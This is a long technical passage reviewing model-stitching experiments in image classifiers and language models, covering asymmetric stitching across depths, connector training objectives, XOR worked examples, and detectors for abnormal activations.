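This suggests why stitching might be asymmetric. A backward stitch would give the receiver a better estimate than it usually gets at that position, and refining that estimate again in the remaining blocks would do little harm. A forward stitch would give the receiver a worse estimate than usual, with fewer blocks left to improve it. The loss should be gradual, though, since the features are the same and only their quality differs.

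Greff and colleagues confine this sharing to a single stage. They hold that the features change to a new level of abstraction where the grid size and channel count change. A ResNet-18 has only two blocks per stage, so of the 28 cells below the diagonal of its stitching matrix, four join blocks in the same stage. The claim that distant blocks of a ResNet share a state therefore goes well beyond their argument. The claim fits a transformer better, because all twelve blocks of a ViT-Ti have the same shape and would form one long stage by their definition.

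Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, limit the claim further. They approximate the final loss by

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j},$$

where $h_j$ is the activation entering block $j$ and $F_j(h_j)$ is what the block adds. Training lowers the loss, so it favours blocks whose additions point against the gradient, and each such block takes a small step toward a better answer. The approximation holds only when the additions are small. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that this describes the higher blocks, while the lowest blocks, or the convolutions that change the shape between stages, build new features. On their account, depth still matters in the early part of a network.

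### Which readings are compatible

Under both the hacking hypothesis and one-way compatibility, the sender layer must separate the classes, because the connector receives only the sender's activation. A deep layer could hold all the label information the receiver needs, and a connector trained on labels could still deliver it in an abnormal form. With a connector that had to produce normal activations, backward stitching between distant layers should fail if exploitation caused the high scores, and should mostly still work if the compatibility is real.

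The hacking hypothesis is harder to reconcile with the version in which deep layers keep nearly all the detail. If an affine map could recover that detail, direct matching would already reproduce the expected activation, and hacking would be unnecessary.

The hacking hypothesis also conflicts with the claim that distant layers share a state, because it assumes that those layers compute different things. It is compatible with Greff and colleagues' narrower claim, since blocks within a stage could be nearly interchangeable even if the high scores between stages come from exploitation.

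One-way compatibility fits well with shared refinement, since a refined estimate can be used wherever a rough one was. The two readings disagree about forward stitching within a stage. It should reduce accuracy only slightly if the blocks refine the same features, but it falls outside the triangle of layer pairs that Hernandez and colleagues found to stitch with high accuracy.

One-way compatibility is also consistent with corresponding layers. By the relative-depth rule, stitching from layer $i$ of one network into layer $j$ of another works if $j/J \le i/I$, and stitching back from $j$ into $i$ works if $i/I \le j/J$. Both hold only when the relative depths are equal. For two eight-block networks, requiring success in both directions reduces the 36 high cells to the eight on the diagonal. Athanasiadis and colleagues similarly suggested averaging the two directions for self-stitching. Identifying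 corresponding layers this way depends on forward stitching truly failing, which is the less secure half of the evidence.

### What each reading predicts

| Question | The connector exploits the receiver | Compatibility runs one way | Layers refine a shared state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How much information does backward stitching need?** | Enough to separate the classes. The deep layer can have lost everything else. | Whatever the receiver's later layers use. This is little for ten classes and more for a detailed output, so such outputs should be harder unless deep layers keep the detail. | Most of the shallow layer's features, which the deep layer holds in refined form if both are in the same stage. |
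| **Does the connector's output look normal to the receiver?** | No, except where the two layers already nearly match. | Close enough that the receiver's next layers respond as usual, even if the connector never trained on labels. | Yes within a stage, because both layers estimate the same features. |
| **Can an experimenter repeat or move layers with no connector?** | No. Distant layers do different work, so accuracy should collapse. | No firm prediction, because compatibility may depend on the connector's translation. | Yes within a stage, with a gradual loss of accuracy. Blocks that build new features are an exception. |
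| **Does any measure recover the corresponding layer?** | Yes, if it does more than reward correct labels. Direct matching and CKA are candidates. | Stitching in one direction does not, but combining both directions should. | It should find the right stage, but blocks within a stage should nearly tie. |

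## What a deep layer must retain for backward stitching to work

On CIFAR-10, backward stitching can succeed even if the deep layer retains only the image's class. The layer may retain much more, but the stitched network's accuracy can be the same either way.

### One activation per class

Imagine a sender whose last block has collapsed completely, so that every cat photograph produces one activation, every truck photograph produces another, and so on for all $K$ classes. Real classifiers only come near this, because their last layers gather each class into a cluster rather than a point. Call the $K$ activations $p_1, \dots, p_K$. They are affinely independent if the differences $p_2 - p_1, \dots, p_K - p_1$ are linearly independent, meaning that no difference is a combination of the others. An affine connector can then send them to any $K$ targets $q_1, \dots, q_K$. A linear map can take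 any values on linearly independent vectors, so some matrix $M$ satisfies

$$M(p_k - p_1) = q_k - q_1 \quad\text{for } k = 2, \dots, K.$$

Setting $b = q_1 - Mp_1$ gives $Mp_k + b = q_k$ for every class.

The targets can be anything, so let $q_k$ be the receiver's shallow activation on one image of class $k$ that it labels correctly. Whenever the sender classifies an image as a cat, the receiver gets the activation for the chosen cat image. The stitched network is then as accurate as the sender, although the receiver gets no other information about the input image. Ten classes need only nine dimensions for this, and the last block of a ResNet-18 has 512 channels.

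The argument still holds if activations scatter somewhat within each class. If every activation lies within a distance $\delta$ of its class point, the connector's output lies within $\|M\|\delta$ of the target, where $\|M\|$ is the largest factor by which $M$ stretches a vector. The answer stays right as long as the receiver gives the same label to everything within that distance of the target. When the class points are close together, $M$ has to stretch more to separate them, so less scatter is tolerable.

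Smith and colleagues stitched clustered noise into trained classifiers, which comes close to this construction in practice because a noise cluster can indicate a class but contains no information about an image. They also successfully stitched in senders that had learned entirely different tasks on different types of data.

Class collapse explains only part of the triangle of successful stitches. It applies to the bottom rows of the stitching matrix, where the sender's last blocks have already grouped the images by class. When block 3 feeds block 1, the classes are probably still mixed together, and the receiver's later layers have to separate them using the image information that block 3 retains.

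The construction is also guaranteed to work for at most $d + 1$ classes, because at most $d + 1$ points in a $d$-dimensional space can be affinely independent. Each ViT-Ti token has 192 numbers, so the limit is 193 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000. The construction therefore doesn't guarantee the high scores that Balogh and Jelasity found between distant ViT-Ti layers on ImageNet. Those scores could still come from class information alone, because the receiver only has to produce the right label, which is a much looser requirement than matching 1,000 chosen targets.

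### What the connector's shape allows

In a convolutional network, the connector cannot produce every possible target. To stitch the last block of a ResNet-18 into the first, Hernandez and colleagues had to copy each value of a 4×4 grid into an 8×8 square before the 1×1 convolution, so all 64 positions in a square end up with the same vector. The receiver gets 16 uniform squares with 64 channels each, or at most 1,024 distinct numbers, whereas its own first block would have supplied 65,536.

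If the sender's activation depends only on the class and the grid position, ten classes and 16 positions give 160 points, few enough in 512 channels that an affine connector could produce any mosaic for any class. This does not guarantee that the receiver will classify any of these mosaics correctly, but the near-90% accuracy in the bottom-left cell shows that it can, since every activation the receiver got there was such a mosaic. A receiver trained on activations that vary from pixel to pixel can evidently classify images from activations with no variation finer than eight pixels.

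If the receiver does well on a mosaic, that doesn't show that the deep layer kept the image's fine detail, because the connector would have flattened that detail anyway.

The last block's output may still contain the fine detail missing from the mosaic. It has 4 × 4 × 512 = 8,192 numbers, and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, so the whole image could fit if the channels hold the fine detail. Recovering it would take a connector that unpacks each 512-channel vector into a different value for each position in its 8×8 square. That connector would need about 2.1 million weights, as many as the one for the opposite direction.

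Hernandez and colleagues instead regenerated images from the activations of different layers, and the images from deeper layers had less detail. This counts against the idea that a network carries nearly everything to its last layer, although it only shows what one reconstruction method could recover.

### The same accuracy from two different layers

The ambiguity can be worked out by hand for the exclusive-or function (XOR). The inputs $(x_1, x_2)$ are the four points of $\{0,1\}^2$, and the label $s$ is 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ and 0 if they match. Let the receiver's shallow layer hold the input unchanged. Its later layers take any activation $(a_1, a_2)$, compute $|a_1 - a_2|$, and output 1 if the result is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Without stitching, the receiver classifies all four inputs correctly.

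Suppose the sender's deep layer holds only $s$. Task-loss matching can produce the connector $s \mapsto (0, s)$, and the receiver then computes $|0 - s| = s$, which is always correct. Direct matching produces the affine function of $s$ closest on average to the true inputs. The two inputs with $s = 0$ average to $(0.5, 0.5)$, and so do the two with $s = 1$, so the best fit is the constant $(0.5, 0.5)$.

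| Input | $s$ | Task-loss output | Squared distance from input | Direct-matching output | Squared distance from input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| **Mean distance** | | | **1.0** | | **0.5** |
| **Accuracy** | | **100%** | | **50%** | |

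The connector with perfect accuracy is twice as far from the expected activations as the one that does no better than guessing. The accurate connector always outputs an activation that the receiver produces on ordinary inputs, but half the time that activation belongs to a different input with the same label. A check for out-of-distribution activations would not flag these errors.

Training on cross-entropy would go further if the receiver's confidence grows with $|a_1 - a_2|$, because the connector $s \mapsto (0, 5s)$ then gives the same labels with a lower loss. Its mean squared distance from the inputs is 11, and the receiver never gets a value of 5 in normal operation. Task-loss matching can therefore drift towards abnormal activations even when normal ones would give the same accuracy.

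Now let the deep layer hold $(x_1, x_2, x_1x_2)$ instead. A residual block can produce this by passing the input through its skip connection and adding the product in an empty third channel. The class is still easy to obtain, because

$$s = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2,$$

and a linear classifier can compute that sum. The affine map that keeps the first two numbers and drops the third recovers the input exactly. Direct matching finds it, with a distance of 0 and an accuracy of 100%. Task-loss matching also scores 100%, but it could get there by the same map or by computing $s$ from the three numbers and sending on $(0, s)$.

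So the backward stitch reaches 100% under task-loss matching whether the deep layer has kept the whole input or only one bit of it, the class. Under direct matching, the stitch here reaches 100% if the layer kept the whole input and 50% if it kept only the class. But if the receiver's layers happened to classify the average of several inputs correctly, instead of getting no information from it, a layer that kept only the class would pass direct matching too.

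### Why forward stitching fails

Forward stitching goes wrong in the example for a different reason. The shallow layer holds the complete input, so it cannot be short of information. Let it feed the receiver's last position, where only a linear classifier remains. An affine connector followed by a linear classifier is itself a linear classifier, so the stitched network answers 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$, for some weights. To get all four points right, it would need

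$$b \le 0, \qquad w_1 + b > 0, \qquad w_2 + b > 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0.$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. Subtracting the last one leaves $b > 0$, which contradicts the first. The rule $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5 > 0$ classifies three of the four points correctly, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. Cross-entropy training does worse, because its optimum on these four points sets both weights to zero and gives every input the same answer.

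Direct matching fails more strikingly. When the receiver's last position holds $(x_1, x_2, x_1x_2)$, the connector can copy the first two numbers, and its best affine estimate of the third is $x_1/2 + x_2/2 - 1/4$. The estimate is never off by more than 0.25, and the connector's output accounts for 10/11 of the variance of the expected activation, about 91%. Yet the classifier's sum becomes

$$x_1 + x_2 - 2\left(\frac{x_1}{2} + \frac{x_2}{2} - \frac{1}{4}\right) = \frac{1}{2}$$

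for every input, and the stitched network is reduced to guessing. The missing 9% of the variance contained everything that mattered for the label.

The same limit applies to the last column of a real network's stitching matrix. In earlier columns, the receiver still runs some nonlinear blocks, but the stitched network skips others, and an affine connector cannot replace them. A failed forward stitch is therefore weak evidence that the shallow layer lacks information. More often, the information is not yet in a form the remaining layers can use.

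### Affine forward stitches in language models

Forward stitching does not always fail as sharply as it did in the small ResNets. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) stitched the intermediate layers of language models onto the models' own last step, the unembedding. This is a linear classifier that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the whole vocabulary, with a normalisation step just before it. The tuned lens is an affine connector from one layer to this last step, skipping every layer in between. Belrose and colleagues trained a separate connector for each layer to reproduce the full model's output probabilities instead of the true next token, so that training would not reward the connector for learning more than the model had.

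They tested models with up to 20 billion parameters, far larger than any network with a published stitching matrix. They scored the predictions by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Perplexity fell steadily as they started the connector from deeper layers. They concluded that stitching works between different layers of a single model.

That conclusion needs a qualification because, even with the tuned lens, early layers gave worse predictions than late ones, as the linear-classifier argument would suggest. The tuned lens was still much better than its predecessor, the logit lens, which feeds an intermediate activation to the unembedding with no learned connector. Next-token prediction also gives partial credit, unlike ten-class accuracy. Some tokens are easy to guess from the previous word, so a shallow layer can lower the perplexity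 considerably without doing what the full model does.

The comparison with the logit lens also shows how much the connector contributed. In one example with GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open language model, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, while the tuned lens did. For two other models, the logit lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. Belrose and colleagues attribute much of this to representational drift, in which the same features take different forms at different depths. An affine map can correct this drift, which is different from computing the missing layers.

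The tuned lens experimenters also tested connectors on layers other than the ones they were trained for. In Pythia 12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, a connector usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss. The loss was larger when a connector trained on layer 5 or later was applied to an earlier layer than when the reverse was done. The experimenters traced this to a few channels with unusually large values, which appear from about that depth. Transfer can therefore work better in one direction because of the scale of a few channels, even when the layers hold the same information about the text. The tuned lens never feeds a deep layer into a shallow one, so it can't show how much detail a deep layer retains.

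### Nonlinear connectors and the work they do

A stronger connector can make even very long forward stitches succeed. Traft (2026), in *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, joined the lower layers of a ResNet-50 to the upper layers of Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and reached an ImageNet accuracy near that of the original models. Traft resized the grid by interpolation and replaced the affine connector with more complex, nonlinear ones, including some bottleneck connectors, which save computation by passing the activation through a narrower middle layer. This result is a counterexample to any general rule that shallow layers can't feed deep ones, but it is unclear how much of the skipped layers' computation the connector did itself.

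In the XOR example, the connector could do the skipped layer's whole computation with one nonlinear unit, because $x_1x_2 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ on the four inputs. A connector with that unit maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1, x_2, x_1x_2)$, which is exactly the expected activation. The forward stitch's accuracy rises from at most 75% to 100%, but a reader can't tell from the accuracy, or from the distance to the expected activation, that the connector has learned the skipped layer from scratch.

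How much each part of a stitched network contributes matters a great deal if the score is meant to measure similarity, though it doesn't matter for Traft's goal of assembling useful networks from existing parts. Two controls would measure the connector's share. The first is to train the same connector into the same upper layers, but from an untrained sender or from raw pixels. The second is to keep the sender and replace the receiver's upper layers with a linear classifier. If either version performed nearly as well as the full stitched network, the trained layers it removed were not contributing much.

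### Stitching as information about the label

Almudévar and Ortega also relate their definition of functional similarity to lossless stitching. Here $Z_1$ is the sender's activation, $Z_2$ the receiver's and $Y$ the label. They call $Z_1$ a Markov blanket between $Z_2$ and $Y$ if $I(Y; Z_2 \mid Z_1) = 0$, and perfectly stitchable into $Z_2$ if some connector gives the stitched network the same cross-entropy as the receiver. Their central proposition is that these two conditions are equivalent, so two layers are functionally similar for a task exactly when each is perfectly stitchable into the other.

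The proposition assumes that the receiver's later layers make the best possible use of $Z_2$ and that the connector can approximate any function. In the XOR example, an unrestricted connector can compute the label from the raw input and can also send $(0, s)$ backward, so both directions succeed and the first and last layers count as functionally similar. The same would hold for any two layers that both determine the label, and even for the raw pixels. With unrestricted connectors, an asymmetry can arise only if one layer has lost information about the label, whereas with affine connectors it can also arise because a layer holds the information in the wrong form, as in XOR.

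The equivalence also holds in only one direction. If $Z_1$ is a Markov blanket, a sufficiently flexible connector can match the receiver's loss, but matching the loss does not imply that $Z_1$ is a Markov blanket. Almudévar and Ortega show that a successful stitch implies $H(Y \mid Z_1) \le H(Y \mid Z_2)$, where $H$ is the uncertainty left about the label, and conclude that $Z_2$ adds nothing, which does not follow. Suppose the label is a balanced yes or no, and two layers each encode it correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Either layer can replace the other with no change in loss. Each leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, but together they leave about 0.26, so each adds about 0.21 bits that the other lacks.

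For accurate classifiers this gap is small, because the information that $Z_2$ adds cannot exceed the stitched network's cross-entropy. The result for limited connectors, in which stitching measures the extra loss, avoids the problem because its predictors are defined to take either layer's activation but not both, so they cannot combine information from the two layers.

Almudévar and Ortega tested the asymmetry on 58 trained models of 14 architectures, one for each combination of architecture and dataset they used. They compared models only within the same dataset and broad family, which gave 314 pairs of models and 12,459 pairs of layers. Of the layer pairs, 2,205 joined fully connected networks and 8,405 joined small convolutional ones, on datasets such as CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The other 1,849 joined ResNets trained on ImageNet. For each layer pair, they trained connectors in both directions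 and subtracted one relative accuracy from the other.

The differences peaked at zero and had heavy tails, so many pairs were nearly symmetric and a substantial number were not. Almudévar and Ortega attribute the peak to neighbouring layers that are nearly identical, and the tails to information that the later layer has lost. They did not sort the pairs by depth or report what share were asymmetric, so their results do not show whether the asymmetry is in the direction lost information would produce or in the direction of the triangle.

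Almudévar and Ortega's second measure, representational similarity, relates more directly to what a layer retains. They fit a connector in each direction by direct matching, compute the share of the target's variance that each connector explains, and keep the lower value. In the XOR example, both versions of the deep layer get the same functional scores, 1 backward and at most 0.75 forward, but the representational score is 0 for the version that holds only the class and about 0.91 for the version that also keeps the input.

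On their trained models, pairs with high representational similarity almost always had a relative accuracy above 0.95, but so did many pairs with low similarity. Layers that share the label information and little else are therefore common, at least in these networks. None of the models was a transformer, so the finding does not cover ViT-Ti.

### Tests that would separate the two causes

To measure how much successful backward stitching depends on class information, an experimenter could train the connector on ordinary activations, then replace each deep activation with the average activation for the class that the sender assigns to the image, and measure the accuracy again. If accuracy hardly changes, the receiver needs only the class. A large drop would mean that the receiver uses differences between images of the same class, which would be more surprising for the last blocks than for the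 middle of the network, where a large drop is the more likely result.

The invariance test that Athanasiadis and colleagues propose addresses the same question without relying on accuracy. They check whether inputs that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other, which ordinary stitching does not test. In the XOR example, the layer that holds only $s$ gives $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ the same activation, while the shallow layer and the layer that holds $(x_1, x_2, x_1x_2)$ give them different ones. If the deep layers of real classifiers give the same activation to images that the receiver's early layers distinguish, a backward stitch has not recovered the expected activation, even if its accuracy is high.

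Changing the task would measure how much detail survives. Almudévar and Ortega proved that layers that are functionally similar on a fine task are also similar on any coarser version of it. They confirmed this on CIFAR-100, whose images are labeled with 100 classes and also with 20 broader groups of five classes. In networks trained on all 100 classes, similarity was at least as high on the 20 groups as on the classes, apart from rare exceptions among pairs that already scored near the maximum.

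In a harder test for a deep layer, the experimenter trains the sender only on the 20 groups and the receiver on all 100 classes, then stitches the sender's last block into the receiver's first and trains the connector on the 100 classes. If the sender has kept only the group, the stitched network can give just one answer per group, so its accuracy cannot exceed 20%. Accuracy well above that would mean the deep layer kept detail that its own training never required. A low score could still come from a connector that cannot pass the detail on, so the experimenter should also train a linear classifier for the 100 classes directly on the sender's last block.

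## Whether the connector gives the receiver normal activations

If a label-trained connector exploits the receiver, its output should differ from the expected activation in some way that the receiver's later layers respond to. Experimenters can measure this difference. Most of the disagreement is about whether the difference produces the accuracy, which is harder to test.

### Distance from the expected activation

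Hernandez and colleagues used mean squared error, the average squared difference between two activations, to check for hacking. They also trained some connectors to produce outputs similar to the expected activation, and these reached low accuracy. They did not find the errors convincing evidence that the label-trained connector was hacking the receiver.

A little algebra shows why such errors are hard to interpret. Let $e(x)$ be the expected activation, $t(x)$ the output of the label-trained connector, and $d(x)$ the output of the best affine fit to $e(x)$, which is what direct matching looks for. The leftover $e - d$ cannot be correlated with any affine function of the sender's activation, because otherwise a better fit would exist. The difference $t - d$ is such a function, so the squared errors add up:

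$$\mathbb{E}\,\|t - e\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|d - e\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|t - d\|^2.$$

In the XOR example, this equation becomes 1.0 = 0.5 + 0.5. The first term on the right is the error that even the best affine connector from this sender layer would leave, and only the second comes from training on labels. A label-trained connector can therefore end up far from the expected activation without exploiting anything. Even the second term includes movement in directions that the receiver ignores.

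The errors are hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the average squared distance between the expected activations of two randomly chosen images. In the XOR example that distance is 1.0, the same as the label-trained connector's error. So although this connector classifies every input correctly, its outputs are on average no closer to the right activations than the expected activation of a random one of the four inputs would be.

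### A detector for each layer

Balogh and Jelasity used a detector instead of a distance measure. They trained this separate network to recognise the activations a given receiver layer produces on ordinary images, then gave it the connector's output.

The detector was first trained as a classifier to predict the class of CIFAR-10 images from their activations at one layer of one receiver. For a convolutional layer, the detector was an entire ResNet-18 that first resized the activation to 32×32. For a transformer layer, it was a ViT-Ti without its input stage.

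A classifier's scores can also indicate how familiar an input is. If $z_1, \dots, z_C$ are the scores for the $C$ classes, the energy of the input is

$$-\log \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{z_c}.$$

When all ten scores are 0, the energy is about −2.3. When one score is 25 and the rest are 0, it is about −25. Low energy means that the detector gives at least one class a high score.

Balogh and Jelasity then trained the detector for another 20 epochs to separate the energies of normal and abnormal activations. The normal activations came from CIFAR-5M, a set of about six million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. The abnormal ones came from 300K Random Images, an auxiliary dataset that other researchers had assembled for this kind of training. The receiver processed both sets of images up to the layer in question. They penalised normal activations with an energy above −25 and abnormal ones with an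 energy below −7, and kept the original classification loss.

Finally, they ran ordinary images through the sender and the connector, and compared the energies of the connector's outputs with those of the receiver's own activations. They summarised the comparison as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connector output has a higher energy than a randomly chosen normal activation. A value of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two groups completely.

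For label-trained connectors, most values were close to 1, even where the stitched network was accurate. The exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. In the transformer and the last part of the ResNet, even connectors between matching layers often produced out-of-distribution activations. In some of these cases, a layer was stitched to itself, and label training moved the connector away from the identity map, the perfect solution it had started from.

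Direct matching, by contrast, gave high accuracy only where the detectors rated its outputs as normal. Balogh and Jelasity took this to confirm their explanation of why the layer identification test failed.

They also ruled out the explanation that the detector was only recognising the smooth or blocky texture that a connector produces when it enlarges a 4×4 grid. In their standard ResNet-18, the detector for the first block separated the outputs much more sharply when the sender's layer had a smaller grid. But in their custom ResNet-18, where every grid has the same size, label-trained connectors between distant layers still produced abnormal activations, and direct matching reached high accuracies with normal activations.

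### What an abnormal activation proves

The detector experiment is good evidence that label training produces unusual activations. It is weaker evidence that the stitched network's accuracy depends on them.

The gap is clearest when a layer is stitched to itself. The identity map already works there, so if the trained connector's output is abnormal, the stitch doesn't need that abnormality to work. Label training can therefore produce abnormal outputs as a side effect, and an abnormal output does not show that two layers are different. The abnormality in backward stitches could also be a side effect, at least in part.

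An AUROC near 1 also doesn't show that a difference is large. Suppose one channel usually has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the connector shifts its values by 0.05. If the values follow bell curves, that channel alone separates the two sets with an AUROC above 0.999. Yet if the other channels have values around 1, the shift may not noticeably affect the receiver's answer. Balogh and Jelasity's detectors learned from unrelated images rather than from small shifts like this one, so they may not be sensitive to such shifts, but a high score doesn't rule out that they detected one.

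The detector may also respond to things that the receiver's own layers do not. Balogh and Jelasity first gave each detector the same architecture as the part of the network that follows the layer. These smaller detectors classified activations well at every depth but were very poor at recognising abnormal ones from deeper layers, so they switched to full networks. They suspected that the smaller detectors lacked the capacity for this task. If so, the receiver's last few blocks probably lack it too. This matters less for backward stitching into an early block, because nearly the whole receiver follows that block.

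Conversely, a normal-looking activation can belong to the wrong image, as half of the label-trained connector's outputs do in the XOR example. The detector would not flag a connector that turned every cat photograph into the normal activation of one particular cat.

High accuracy under direct matching is better evidence of normal activations than high accuracy under label training, because direct matching compares each output with the expected activation for the same image. The connector can still output an average over similar images when the sender has lost the details that distinguish them.

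### Training on the receiver's later layers

Functional latent alignment, which Athanasiadis and colleagues proposed as a middle course, adds the receiver's later layers to the direct-matching objective. Let $\tilde a_j(x) = T_\theta(f_{\le i}(x))$ be the connector's output, and let $\tilde a_l(x)$ be the activation that the receiver then produces at a later layer $l$ of the stitched network. The connector minimises

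$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{l=j}^{p} C_l\, \frac{\|\tilde a_l(x) - g_{\le l}(x)\|}{\|g_{\le l}(x)\|}\right],$$

where $p$ is the second-to-last layer and the weights $C_l$ are non-negative and add up to 1. Athanasiadis and colleagues weight all layers equally by default. Dividing by the size of the normal activation stops layers with large values from dominating the sum. The first term is direct matching, apart from this scaling.

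The later terms change which errors the loss penalizes most. Let $\varepsilon$ be a small error in the connector's output. At layer $l$ it becomes roughly $J_l\varepsilon$, where the matrix $J_l$ describes how sensitive that layer is to each number in the stitched activation. The loss penalizes an error many times over if later layers amplify it, but only once, in the first term, if they cancel it. Label training would not penalize an error that later layers cancel.

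Two experiments at matching depths show how much this can matter. In the first, Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched two ResNet-18s that classified about 94% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0% of adversarial ones, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause mistakes. They trained the connector on adversarial images. When the training targets were labels or the receiver's output probabilities, the stitched network gained accuracy on adversarial images and lost accuracy on ordinary ones. With functional latent alignment or direct matching, it gained no accuracy on adversarial images unless at least one of the two networks had learned to resist them. An affine map trained on labels can evidently supply an ability that neither network has, so the hacking hypothesis is more plausible than it seemed from the connector's size alone.

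In the second experiment, each training image carried a small marker that identified its class, and neither network had been trained on these markers before. Connectors trained on labels learned to rely on the markers and did worse on clean images. Connectors trained with functional latent alignment were less affected, but they still exploited the markers' position when the sender's deeper layers came from a network trained on ImageNet classes and the receiver had been trained on CIFAR-10.

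That failure is informative because functional latent alignment never uses labels. However, the receiver's last activations already group images by class, and a linear classifier can predict the class from them. Training a connector to reproduce those activations therefore gives it nearly the same information as the receiver's own predictions would. Functional latent alignment is label-free in a narrower sense than direct matching.

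### Backward stitching without labels

In the May 2025 preprint, Athanasiadis and colleagues applied functional latent alignment to all 81 combinations of nine positions in a ResNet-18 (the first convolution and the eight blocks). Backward stitching still did much better than forward stitching, so they attribute the asymmetry to the networks rather than to the labels.

They also varied how many later layers the objective included. With only the stitched layer, which amounts to direct matching, backward stitching beat forward stitching for some pairs, such as position 5 into position 3. This advantage did not hold for pairs further apart, toward the bottom-left corner of the matrix. As they added one, two and three later layers, the high scores spread smoothly back into that region. This fits their view that the later layers guide the connector to what an early position needs.

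The same trend fits the hacking hypothesis almost as well, because each added layer reduces the weight on the stitched layer. Adding later layers could help by training the connector to avoid the errors that matter, or by letting it stray from the expected activation. Accuracy alone cannot separate these explanations, but the error at the stitched layer could if it stayed about the same while accuracy rose.

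One result does suggest that a deep layer can hold more information than its own network's answer. Using functional latent alignment, Athanasiadis and colleagues also stitched senders trained on ten ImageNet classes into CIFAR-10 receivers. With the sender's second-to-last layer as input, the stitched network reached 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. Skipping five layers between networks both trained on CIFAR-10 gave 59%. The ten ImageNet classes may look like some CIFAR-10 classes, so part of the 60% could come from the sender's own categories.

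Athanasiadis and colleagues also dispute how Balogh and Jelasity fitted direct matching. The earlier fit used only 100 training images and did not update the receiver's batch statistics, which are the average and spread of each channel that a ResNet stores during training and uses to rescale its activations. If a connector's output has a different average from the normal activation, the stored values rescale it wrongly. When Athanasiadis and colleagues fitted direct matching on the whole training set and let the statistics update, they found that the original procedure had put the method at a disadvantage.

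The small sample is a bigger problem for backward stitching than for stitching at matching depths. The last block of a ResNet-18 outputs a 4×4 grid, so 100 images provide only 1,600 vectors of 512 channels. Interpolating them to a 32×32 grid adds positions but no information. For each output channel, the fit estimates 513 coefficients from 1,600 examples, many of which are neighbours in the same image. Low scores from direct matching in the bottom-left corner could therefore reflect a poor fit as well as a real mismatch.

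However, updating the batch statistics means the receiver is no longer completely frozen. Each of its normalisation steps adapts to the stitched activations, and some of the recovered accuracy may come from this adaptation. This concern does not apply to Balogh and Jelasity's transformers, which have no stored batch statistics.

### Whether two layers confuse the same images

The version of the paper that Athanasiadis and colleagues published at ICML in 2026 no longer includes cross-layer stitching experiments, so the evidence for backward stitching without labels comes from the preprint. The published experiments compare networks that rely on different cues, networks stitched on marked images, and networks with and without training against adversarial images. The paper repeats these experiments on two convolutional networks and two transformers.

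Athanasiadis and colleagues added their invariance test because Smith and colleagues had reported misleading stitches. The test requires that inputs with nearly identical activations at the sender's layer also produce similar activations in the receiver.

To find such inputs, they begin with random noise and adjust its pixels over 200 steps, until the sender's layer responds to it almost exactly as it responds to a chosen photograph $x$. The result $x'$ satisfies

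$$\frac{\|f_{\le i}(x') - f_{\le i}(x)\|}{\|f_{\le i}(x)\|} \le \rho$$

for a small tolerance $\rho$. They then train the connector on these substitute images, with the receiver's own response to them as the target, and measure how closely the stitched network's output probabilities agree with the receiver's. If the receiver also treats $x'$ like $x$, the connector learns a map that works for ordinary photographs. If it doesn't, the connector learns to reproduce the receiver's response to something that looks like noise, and agreement falls. Training on the true labels defeats the purpose, because a label contains nothing about how the receiver responds.

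Under this test, networks trained against adversarial images looked less similar to ordinary networks than standard stitching had suggested, and connectors mostly stopped exploiting the markers. Athanasiadis and colleagues also stitched networks to themselves, where the correct connector is the identity. Direct matching gave nearly perfect agreement, but training on output probabilities failed on the larger transformer.

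They call the new requirement backward compatibility and the ordinary one forward compatibility, but neither term refers to depth.

Applying the test across depths would probably reverse the triangle of high scores. Within one network, two inputs with identical activations at layer $i$ must also have identical activations at every later layer, because the later layers depend only on layer $i$'s output. Forward stitching would therefore always meet the new requirement in self-stitching, at least when the match is exact. Backward stitching often would not, since a deep layer can give identical activations to images that an earlier layer distinguishes. Such a failure would show that the deep layer had lost information, but not whether the connector had exploited the receiver.

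### Small errors that grow

Experiments on larger models suggest that distance at the stitched layer is an unreliable measure of success. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* reports experiments on two 24-layer transformers, DINOv2 (trained on images alone) and SigLIP2 (trained on images with text). A small nonlinear connector trained by direct matching reduced the average distance at the stitched layer to about 0.001. The distance at the final layer was much larger, especially when the stitch was near the input. The paper suggests that the frozen layers accumulate small mismatches and may amplify them.

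The raw distances are not quite comparable, because activations at different layers can differ in scale. In a better comparison from the paper, a connector trained only to reproduce the receiver's final activations had a far smaller error in those activations but a similarly low distance at the stitched layer. Two connectors can therefore be about equally close to the expected activation and affect the output very differently.

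This second method closely resembles functional latent alignment with all the weight on the last term. It kept the error at the stitched layer small, so guidance from the end of the network does not necessarily push the connector toward abnormal activations. This supports Athanasiadis and colleagues' interpretation of their cross-layer results, but only indirectly, because every stitch between the two large models joined layers at the same position.

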